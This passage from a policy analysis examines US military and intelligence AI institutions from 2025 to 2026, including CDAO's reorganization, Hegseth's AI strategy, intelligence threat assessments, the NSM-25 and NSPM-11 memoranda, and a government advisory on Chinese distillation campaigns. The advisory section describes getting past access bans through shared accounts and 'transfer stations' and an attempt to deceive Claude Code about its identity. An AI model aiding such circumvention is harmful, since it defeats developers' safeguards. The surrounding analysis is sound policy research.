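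If Congress grants the fiscal 2027 request for Maven, the money CDAO supervises will rise steeply, but more because commanders like Maven than because of anything CDAO has said about frontier AI. The available figures therefore give little support to the claim's second prediction, that funding rises with the framing, though they are too incomplete to refute it.

### Losing direct access to the Deputy Secretary

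In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three weeks later, on August 14, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the head of CDAO to report to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, rather than to Feinberg himself. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called this "an effective demotion". The order also undid a change that Congress had made for the Joint AI Center four years earlier, with encouragement from the National Security Commission on AI.

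Feinberg wrote that the move would carry out the White House plan by putting AI research, engineering and use under one person. A defense official promised it would deliver "AI superiority from laboratory to battlefield" without adding layers of review. Jack Shanahan, who had led the Joint AI Center, thought it would have the opposite effect, whatever the intention. When an organization loses its direct line to the secretary or deputy secretary, he said, the rest of the military hears, "This isn't a priority."

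Shanahan's worry had some precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit had once reported to the same undersecretary, and senior officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence". Congress ordered the unit to report directly to the Secretary of Defense in the fiscal 2024 defense act. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth placed the unit under Michael's overall supervision as part of a wider reorganization, Breaking Defense reported.

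Andrew Mapes, then CDAO's acting deputy head, disagreed with the critics. By May 2026 he was saying that the new arrangement let the office "move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He was unlikely to criticize his boss's reorganization in public, but the office did launch several large projects in the months after the move. Having a powerful undersecretary in charge may have helped the office more than reporting directly to a busy deputy secretary.

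The episode still fits poorly with the claim. The administration was describing AI as a race more loudly than any before it, so a constituency that profits from such talk should have gained authority. Instead, CDAO was moved down a level, having already lost many senior leaders and technical staff since January. If anyone in the Pentagon benefited from the race language, it was Michael, whose responsibilities went well beyond AI.

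### "Speed wins"

Hegseth signed three memos on AI, data and innovation on January 9, 2026, and promoted them in a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One was a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He opened it under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" and quoted President Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI for "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security".

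The strategy centers on seven "pace-setting projects", which are meant to show the rest of the department how fast AI work can go.

- Three concern combat. In Swarm Forge, military units and engineers try out new ways of fighting with drones and other AI systems. Agent Network uses AI agents to help plan operations and choose targets. Ender's Foundry is for simulations.
- Two concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence about an enemy's weapons into new American ones more quickly, and Project Grant is about deterrence.
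- GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents serve the whole department. The second is to produce a "playbook" for building AI agents that do office work.

CDAO's job is to provide what the projects need. Each project has a leader who must show progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and the research undersecretary, with first demonstrations due in July 2026, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Hegseth gave the office 30 days to define "deployment velocity metrics", which measure how quickly AI gets into use. The newest commercial models should also reach military users within 30 days of public release, which Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* calls the "30-day AI Model Parity requirement".

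All of these measures compare the Pentagon with its own deadlines or with American companies. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying the department would "match the velocity of America’s AI industry". An official could meet every target without knowing anything about China's progress. If the main purpose were to stay ahead of China, at least one measure would presumably track whether the United States was doing so.

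In the strategy, Hegseth still described military AI as a race that would continue for the foreseeable future, and he told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what people intend, though in a memo about management it could also mean agreement among offices. On either reading, he put speed ahead of caution. This is strong evidence for the claim's third prediction, and for the fourth, that such offices give less weight to shared dangers.

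The office's history is weaker evidence about why its tone changed. The strategy came from Hegseth, who had far more at stake than CDAO's budget and gave the office its orders. CDAO had much the same job in 2023 as in 2026, and the same general reason to want the Pentagon to buy more AI, but the President, the Secretary and the quality of the models had changed. Martell's doubts were about the chatbots of 2023, which made more mistakes than their successors, so better technology may explain some of the office's new confidence. It doesn't explain the language of dominance, which the White House was already using.

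### From Maven to Amazon and back

In his January speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, Hegseth announced that Cameron Stanley would be the next head of CDAO. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth also thanked Elon Musk, who controlled both SpaceX and xAI, and announced that xAI's model, Grok, would join GenAI.mil.

Stanley is an Air Force veteran who once led Project Maven. He then worked on national security at Amazon Web Services before returning to the Pentagon, according to CDO Magazine (2026). His office has overseen Maven again since March 2026. He therefore has professional ties to the program, a large vendor and the office that decides what to buy.

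Martell had also come from a technology company, and his successor in 2024, Radha Plumb, had worked at Google. Matty, who followed in 2025, had built up the Army's AI center. With Stanley, the office has had four permanent heads in under four years. The Pentagon's newest chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, is responsible for "working directly with America’s frontier AI labs", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Taps Gavin Kliger as CDO Amid AI Push*.

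People who move between the Pentagon and companies that sell it AI are likely to believe in the product, so they have a reason to want the Pentagon to adopt more commercial AI, whatever the justification. Stanley's remarks fit this. At an industry event in 2026, he said the United States had three advantages "that no other country has", in warfighting, intelligence and running a large organization, and that he wanted to use them to defeat its enemies. He then spent much of his time on Maven's record in Iran and on a purchasing system designed "to build [aircraft] carriers in 10 years, not AI systems in six months", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW Restructures AI Enterprise to Accelerate Battlefield Innovation*. His main complaint in that account is about American bureaucracy.

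The rapid turnover also makes it less likely that a settled group is protecting its own power. A director who stays 18 months has little time to build up influence, although career staff and contractors may stay much longer.

### A new name for the same technology

On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Despite the new name, the Pentagon has not set up an office to build superintelligence, a term researchers usually use for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people.

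The name comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29. Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law. The new term therefore covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, including software that predicts when a helicopter part will fail.

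The order did not change existing laws, contracts or regulations. The Pentagon likewise promised that existing programs and requests for bids would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner", in an announcement republished in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The visible changes were a logo, a web address and new social media accounts. The Treasury and the State Department, among others, also retitled their chief AI officers, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Because the retitling extended beyond the Pentagon, it is weak evidence of CDAO officials' motives.

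Stanley used the occasion to describe the office's purpose in grander terms than Hicks, who had written about coordination. Stanley said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". He named no rival, but the stated goal was now superiority over other militaries.

The name could come to mean more later, because Trump ordered Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence for Congress to consider. Six days before the order, Kratsios argued at the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international bodies that might constrain innovation. He was arguing directly against one form of the shared-threat framing, and he was speaking for the White House, which has no need to defend CDAO's budget.

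The rebranding has also made the office harder to follow. Vincent reports that its website now lists only two leaders, Stanley and Mapes, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running Maven. An anonymous source said several other senior posts were vacant.

### Three people out of ten

CDAO is also responsible for making sure that the military uses AI safely and lawfully, an effort the Pentagon calls Responsible AI. In October 2026 GAO published an audit of this effort, *Artificial Intelligence*. A 2023 memo had authorized ten posts for the work at CDAO, including an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled three by February 2026. CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

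The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then. The three people were not expected to check every one themselves, because CDAO writes guidance and the military services apply it. But the council where the services and CDAO discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, reports that during the gap officials from four parts of the department ran into problems they would have liked to discuss.

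The difference from the work on speed is striking.

| | Deploying AI faster | Using AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| Senior attention | Monthly progress reports to the Deputy Secretary | A working council that lapsed for more than half a year |
| Power | A "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive rules not set by law | Guidance for the military services to carry out |
| People | A special program to recruit from industry and universities | Three of ten authorized posts filled |
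| Progress | First project demonstrations due within six months | 29 of 64 planned tasks unfinished about four years after the plan |

Hegseth also redefined Responsible AI in January. He said it would mean truthful AI, used securely and within the law, and that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". He listed testing and evaluation as possible barriers to progress, along with contracting and limits on data sharing.

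The speed campaign alone probably does not explain the shortage of safety staff. The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth's strategy, and the officials responsible blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. CDAO was losing people of all kinds in 2025. The department has been slow to staff AI work generally, and told GAO that it would need more money just to identify its AI workforce fully. A fair test would compare the vacancy rate among the responsible-AI staff, seven out of ten posts, with the rate in the rest of the office. If half of all posts were empty, the responsible-AI vacancies would seem less deliberate.

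The military services were also doing some of the work. Nine of the ten organizations GAO surveyed had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so, although GAO warned that its sample did not represent the whole department. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

Responsible AI also differs from the shared-threat framing. Its staff try to make American systems reliable and lawful, and negotiating limits with China is not part of their job. The Pentagon justified the work in its 2022 plan as a way to adopt AI faster, because soldiers use tools they trust. GAO's auditors, who gain nothing from a larger military AI budget, used the rivalry to argue for more caution, beginning their report with a warning that adversaries were investing heavily in AI.

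Other evidence suggests that Hegseth's preference for speed had little to do with AI in particular. In May 2025 he ordered the office that tests new weapons under combat conditions to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. That office evaluates aircraft, ships and missiles as well as software. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, he expected the cut to save $300 million a year.

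## The intelligence agencies' AI programs

The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other US intelligence agencies buy AI for their own work, as the Pentagon does. They also write the official assessments of how good other countries' AI is, and Maven's managers and the heads of the Joint AI Center mostly got their view of China from them. If budgets do give officials a stake in framing AI as a rivalry, that stake matters more at the intelligence agencies than at the Pentagon, because leaders rely on these agencies when they decide whether AI is a race.

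### Buying AI and judging China's

An agency head who wants money for AI can persuade Congress more easily if China's AI is strong and improving, and the same person employs the analysts who report on it. Their reports can be slanted even if nobody orders it. An agency that assigned fifty analysts to Chinese AI companies and two to AI accidents would learn much more about the companies, and its reports would reflect that. The agencies' roles as users of AI and as analysts of foreign AI are both growing. The NSA has used one of Anthropic's models, and a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered more intelligence collection on foreign AI.

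In a well-known precedent, Air Force intelligence around 1960 gave higher estimates of the Soviet Union's long-range missiles than the CIA, the Army or the Navy did. The Air Force stood to get new missiles in response, though its officers may well have believed their numbers. After satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies' joint estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, far below the Air Force's figures.

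The agencies now have several safeguards against this. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to stay independent of political considerations, say how sure they are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider other explanations. On major questions, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, gathers the views of several agencies and can publish their disagreements. The council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees all the agencies. In its threat assessment, ODNI (2024) reported that the council and four agencies thought COVID-19 had most likely spread from an animal, that the FBI and the Department of Energy thought a laboratory accident was more likely, and that the CIA and one other agency could not decide. The House and Senate intelligence committees also see the classified budgets and reports.

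The standards control how analysts answer a question more than which questions they get. The committees that question the agencies' judgment also authorize their spending, so they hear about the threat from the same people who are asking for money. None of the safeguards gives much protection against a President with strong views. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's two top officials after the council contradicted the administration about a Venezuelan gang. Her office said it was ending the politicization of intelligence.

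### Why the agencies wanted AI

The oldest of the programs is In-Q-Tel, an investment fund the CIA set up in 1999. Its founders worried that commercial software had overtaken the agency's own and that officers had more information than they could handle, and their case for the fund did not involve China.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which later took over Maven's image recognition, also had more imagery than its analysts could review. Its director, Robert Cardillo, estimated in 2017 that at the current pace it would need more than 8 million imagery analysts by 2037. Its AI tools now sort images and mark possible targets for people to check, and the NSA uses AI to process foreign languages, according to the trade publication OODA Loop.

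Cardillo's estimate reappears in *The AIM Initiative* (AIM stands for "augmenting intelligence using machines"). ODNI released the document, the first AI strategy for all 17 agencies, on January 16, 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019). Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, opened it by saying that the agencies had to close the gap between the data they collected and the decisions people made with it.

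Officials named Russia and China in the summary as adversaries that were "investing aggressively" in AI for military and intelligence work. Further on, they called AI one of the battlegrounds in "a technology-based arms race", a phrase that Jack Shanahan at the Joint AI Center avoided. Their spending plan hardly reflects this. They wanted to put their data and computers in order first, then buy commercial software, then develop tools that combine different kinds of intelligence, and in the long run pay for basic research. They also wrote that there was "very little theory" to predict when machine learning would fail, and that this was unacceptable in any national security system. They pointed out that all the AI then in use was narrow, so the arms race they had in mind was not over frontier AI.

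In the CIA's best-known reorganization of these years, its director, William Burns, created a China Mission Center in October 2021 to bring together the agency's work on the country. He called an increasingly adversarial Chinese government the most important geopolitical threat of the century. On the same day he created a separate center for technology and transnational issues, which grouped new technologies with climate change and global health. The CIA described all of these as matters of American competitiveness. In 2023 the agency's branch that studies public information announced its own chatbot, mainly to help officers search a growing mass of material.

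The NSA's AI Security Center comes closest to fitting the claim. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared. He said that the United States should not take its lead in AI for granted and that adversaries, above all China, would try to steal or corrupt American systems. The center advises companies and agencies on how to protect their AI systems. But it would also have plenty of work if leaders saw frontier AI as a shared danger, because a stolen model can be dangerous in anyone's hands.

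### Money that outsiders can't trace

The government publishes two intelligence budget totals each year. One is for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and work that serves the whole government. The other is for the Military Intelligence Program, which funds intelligence that mainly serves military commanders.

| Fiscal year | National (billions) | Military (billions) | Total (billions) |
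|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $54.6 | $18.4 | $73.0 |
| 2018 | $59.4 | $22.1 | $81.5 |
| 2019 | $60.2 | $21.5 | $81.7 |
| 2020 | $62.7 | $23.1 | $85.8 |
| 2021 | $60.8 | $23.3 | $84.1 |
| 2022 | $65.7 | $24.1 | $89.8 |
| 2023 | $71.7 | $27.9 | $99.6 |
| 2024 | $76.5 | $29.8 | $106.3 |
| 2025 (request) | $73.4 | $28.2 | $101.6 |
| 2026 (request) | $81.9 | $33.6 | $115.5 |

The total rose by 46 percent from 2017 to 2024, while consumer prices rose by more than a quarter. The largest increase in dollars came in fiscal 2023. The administration sent Congress its request for that year in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so excitement about chatbots can't have caused the increase.

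The share of the intelligence budget that goes to AI is classified, and the public text of the intelligence authorization acts mostly assigns duties. The act for fiscal 2023, for example, made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for AI policies and standards across the agencies. Testimony hasn't revealed much about spending either; Gabbard discussed AI before the Senate Intelligence Committee in March 2026 without saying what the agencies spend on it.

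The best public clue to the agencies' AI spending is a line in the 2019 strategy, where officials wrote that the agencies were investing "a fraction" of what the Defense Department was. That could mean half or a twentieth, and the line is seven years old. If AI took 1 percent of the 2024 total, it would have cost about $1.1 billion, and at 5 percent about $5.3 billion. No public information makes either figure more likely. The totals also don't show whether agencies moved money into AI from other work. The claim's second prediction, that funding rises with the framing, therefore can't be tested here.

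### What the threat assessments said about AI

The agencies' judgments are easier to follow than their spending because ODNI publishes an unclassified threat assessment every year. NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019) quotes that year's assessment, which already referred to "the global race to develop artificial intelligence". Analysts expected the race to speed up the development of specialized systems with national security uses.

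The more recent assessments differ in where they put AI as well as in what they say about it.

| Year | Main passage on AI | On China | On dangers to many countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chapter on transnational issues | Supercomputers and the collection of genetic data | AI and biotechnology spreading too fast for governments to "prevent dangerous outcomes" |
| 2024 | Chapter on transnational issues | AI for surveillance, health care and weapons | Deepfakes, AI-made computer viruses, new chemical weapons |
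| 2025 | Chapter on China | A strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030 | None in that passage |
| 2026 | Chapter on technology | "The most capable competitor", with the same 2030 goal | The need for people to keep control of machines |

Avril Haines, Gabbard's predecessor, presented the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment. That assessment and the 2024 one came close to the shared-threat framing, although neither proposed joint limits. The 2025 assessment omitted that material. It discussed AI mainly as part of China's plan to become a technological superpower, and warned that China's military would probably use language models to create fake news and imitate people (ODNI, 2025).

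The change of administration seems to explain the removal of the passage on AI's dangers better than the rivalry framing does. The agencies had the same reasons to want AI money in 2024 as in 2025, and the cut went well beyond AI. The 2024 assessment had chapters on climate, health and other shared problems, while the contents page of ODNI's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) lists only criminals and terrorists, four hostile or rival states, and cooperation among those states.

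Some of it came back a year later in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), where analysts called it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines" and wanted careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before wide use. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, went further and warned senators about machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This is an unusual warning from an official with a supposed stake in the race, although Gabbard mentioned only the interests of Americans.

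Gabbard also told the senators that the assessment followed the order of priorities in the President's security strategy. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported that AI disinformation and election interference, which had drawn much comment in 2024, had almost disappeared from the assessment, after the administration and its party had dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation. Politics probably explains this omission too, since an agency looking for reasons to spend more on AI would have kept the subject and used Russia and China as examples.

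The 2026 assessment doesn't seem written to make China look as frightening as possible. It puts the United States in the lead in AI, and its foreword warns against thinking that every problem in the world threatens the country directly. The 2030 goal comes from the Chinese government's own 2017 plan. A review in The National Interest (2026) praised the sections on adversaries but complained that the agencies had hedged on the most pressing threats.

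The analysts observed that the American lead in AI was "driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems", but they didn't ask whether this might leave everyone less safe. They did make that kind of argument about space elsewhere in the same document, observing that a nuclear explosion there would harm every country's satellites and that improvements to American satellites could push rivals to build new weapons.

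Journalists sometimes add the rivalry with China themselves. At a hearing in March, Gabbard described an August 2025 extortion operation in which hackers had used an AI tool. According to the published transcript, she did not attribute the operation to any country, but Defense One's report of the hearing called it "China-run".

### Six companies accused

On September 8, 2026, the date MeriTalk gives, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The agencies were the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect American networks. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), is about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions,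 collects the answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them, and uses these to train its own model. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is legitimate in itself, but objected to companies doing it in secret and against the terms of use.

| Company | Period | Main accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used 12 American models to train its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Used data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 |
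| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve coding and customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Copied reasoning and coding skills from Claude and Gemini models for its M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve coding and agents in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 |

According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around the American companies' ban on Chinese customers. When one route was blocked, software switched to another. MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

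The basic accusation has support from outside the government. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation attacks in February, according to Lawfare. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described one attack with 100,000 queries. The companies compete with the Chinese developers, so they have an interest in the accusation being believed, but they also hold the account records.

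The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the longest in the advisory, don't explain how the agencies know what they report, and some details look careless. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. At least eight of the twelve American models it supposedly used to train them came out after both. The agencies may have meant the updates DeepSeek made to both models during 2025, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the twelve, until late September, which seems too late to count as the middle of the year. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI had published for anyone to download and build on. These problems don't make the main accusation false, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists very closely.

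The document described in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) is better understood as a security warning to companies than as an intelligence advisory, which is Stan's term for it. The agencies asked American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they found, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspected copying. How much the copying has helped China hardly matters for those purposes, and the agencies' opinion on it is the weakest part of the advisory.

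China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) notes that the two governments were about to hold talks, so both had reason to sound firm. In these reports, the ministry defends distillation in general but doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which are harder to defend.

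### How much copying explains

The three agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because a company can put a lot of effort into something that contributes only part of its success.

The White House had been more careful in April. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, wrote in a memo that distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he also wrote that the copies could not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

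If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. But late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or write code, good examples help far more than ordinary text. DeepSeek improved the reasoning of several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. So distillation could account for much of a model's skill at particular tasks but little of its general knowledge, and it would supply none of the computing power needed to train it.

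Copying has most likely saved Chinese companies time and money, and they would probably have had strong models without it, though later. One test would be whether the gap widens once American companies get better at blocking the copying.

If copying is the core of China's progress, the United States can protect its lead by closing accounts, and has less reason to negotiate over limits. If China can build strong models on its own, blocking accounts only delays it, and Washington will eventually have to choose between a long race and some kind of agreement. Qian, an analyst quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, said that such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

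The advisory is strong evidence for the claim's third prediction, that officials apply the rivalry framing to frontier AI. The agencies named the most capable models and described the copying as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". They could have stressed a shared danger, that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and help anyone who wants to build a weapon. Kratsios did raise the loss of safeguards in April, but the safeguards he mentioned were meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

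It is less clear that the advisory had a budget motive. An agency that wanted to exaggerate China's AI would be unlikely to say that China's best AI companies depended on copying. The NSA and CISA do gain a larger role in protecting American AI companies, and the threat of Chinese theft justifies that role better than Chinese parity in AI would.

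## The presidential memoranda of 2024 and 2026 and the dispute with Anthropic

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of copying American models. This was close to what President Trump had ordered three months earlier, when he told the NSA and several departments to help AI companies protect their best models, including from "malicious distillation attacks". In the same memorandum, he told the national security agencies to use those models much more themselves.

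Until late 2024, Pentagon and intelligence officials largely decided for themselves whether to try frontier models. Joe Biden ordered them to do so in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed on October 24, 2024, and Trump did the same in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced it on June 5, 2026. Such memoranda provide no money, but officials can cite them when they ask Congress for funding.

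### Two sets of orders

On five points, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) compares with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) as follows.

| | NSM-25 (Biden, 2024) | NSPM-11 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead the world in safe AI, use it for national security, and build international rules for it | A "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" |
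| Rivals | "Strategic competitors" who are trying to catch up; no country named | "Adversaries and strategic competitors" who use AI with little human oversight; no country named |
| Frontier models | Use powerful AI "with appropriate safeguards"; recommend better buying rules within 210 days | Make the most advanced models widely available "without delay"; update buying procedures within 120 days |
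| Safeguards | A framework of banned and "high-impact" uses; voluntary tests of new models for dangers to the public | Tests of reliability and control; responsibility on commanders; a governance policy to follow within 90 days |
| Tasks that need money | Computing facilities; tests for cyber, nuclear, chemical and biological dangers | Secure computing facilities; a test range; intelligence on foreign AI; a reserve of outside experts |

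Official policy already described frontier AI partly as a contest before Trump returned to office. Biden warned that a government too slow to use AI "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", and that competitors might soon put so much into research that American developers could not match them without help.

Biden combined the contest framing with a good deal of the shared-threat framing, though. He told the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It was to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other models with such capabilities. The NSA and the Department of Energy were to run classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. Biden also gave the State Department 120 days to write a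 strategy for international AI norms, with guidance on engaging with competitors.

Trump gave the State Department the much narrower job of sharing intelligence with allies about threatening foreign AI. He said nothing about talks with rivals. The tests he ordered mainly check whether a system works as its government users intend and whether they can correct it when it doesn't.

The change of president explains the difference between the two memoranda better than the agencies' interests do. The same agencies stood to gain from both, so if their interests had decided the wording, the 2024 text should have looked more like the 2026 one. But by 2026 the agencies were also using frontier models much more and had more to lose from limits on the models.

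Trump set a domestic benchmark for the new buying procedures, as Hegseth had with his 30-day rule. Trump wanted the procedures to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

Trump's order on foreign AI is closer to what the claim predicts. In 2024 Biden had asked for a review of whether the government's intelligence priorities covered foreign spying on American AI companies. Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI itself, from chips to applications. The order also covers foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or "strategic competitiveness", which could include another country's safety law if it held back American companies. To carry out this order, agencies will need more analysts to watch foreign AI, but Trump created no comparable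 job of studying accidents abroad or openings for cooperation.

He also ordered a plan, due on September 3, 2026, for giving the agencies enough advanced computing, including new high-security facilities. He made the facilities subject to available appropriations. The memorandum supports a request for AI computing money that the Pentagon had made to Congress that spring, before he signed.

### Speed, guardrails or caution

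Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Trump's wording supports this, as he opened the memorandum by complaining that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" and wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment. But Biden had also told agencies to approve AI systems faster. The two presidents differed less over speed than over how much review should come before deployment.

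The journal also noted that the memorandum provides no way to enforce its promises on civil liberties. If an agency head makes an exception for a company that Trump's policy would exclude, the White House must be notified in writing within 30 days, but the memorandum sets no similar requirement for its ban on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the guardrails were gone. Its main evidence was the framework issued alongside NSM-25, which prohibited some uses and required extra checks on others. Trump did rescind NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and his memorandum contains no similar list of restrictions. But he also ordered a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days, with reporting requirements, and wanted it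 to resemble the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. EPIC was right about what was removed, but whether the guardrails are weaker in practice depends on the new policy, which officials had not yet written when EPIC published its criticism four days after Trump signed the memorandum.

EPIC also objected that Trump promised to protect the privacy of "American citizens", when the law protects many noncitizens too. The text does use that phrase, but the same paragraph requires agencies to respect constitutional protections in general.

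In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, written for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2026) sees "a more cautious, custodial stance", which seems to contradict the other two readings. The disagreement arises partly because EPIC compares the memorandum with Biden's policy, while Klare compares it with Trump's own 2025 orders, which told officials to dismantle rules on AI. NSPM-11 gives testing more attention than those orders did.

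Even so, "custodial" fits the text better than "cautious", because the government mainly restrains its suppliers rather than itself. The surveillance ban that Klare cites covers only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which officials were already barred from conducting. Some of the caution in Klare's article comes from a separate executive order of June 2, 2026. Under that order, the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models", and developers can voluntarily submit them for government review before release.

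That order is also relevant to the claim about budgets. It gave the NSA a new role because frontier models are dangerous, not because China might build them first.

Two former officials were more sympathetic to the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael Horowitz found "more continuity than change", because both presidents wanted people in the chain of command to answer for what AI does. This is true of accountability, but Trump left out international rules. Vinh Nguyen, who had been the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the government was coming to depend on companies it could not replace. On this view, Trump was trying to gain some leverage over them.

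Nguyen's explanation probably accounts for the most, because it shows why Trump wanted commercial models everywhere at once but treated the companies that make them with suspicion.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, allows such weapons, but designers must let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many new types also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

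The update was due on September 3, 2026, and it is unclear whether Hegseth has issued it. Small Wars Journal said he might loosen the standard for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and keep it for lethal ones. Horowitz, who used to direct the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, said people were already expecting an update when Trump asked for one.

Because the directive is a policy and not a law, the Secretary can rewrite it. So a company that lets the Pentagon use its model for any lawful purpose can't rely on the directive to keep that model out of autonomous weapons. This was part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

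### Two limits that Anthropic kept

Nguyen and Horowitz both connect the memorandum's contract terms to the dispute with Anthropic. Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against his policies. One of those policies bars any "commercial entity or adversary" from disabling, degrading or substantially changing a system that troops depend on without the government's approval. It is unusual for a president to put American suppliers and foreign enemies in the same clause. Agency heads can allow exceptions for up to a year.

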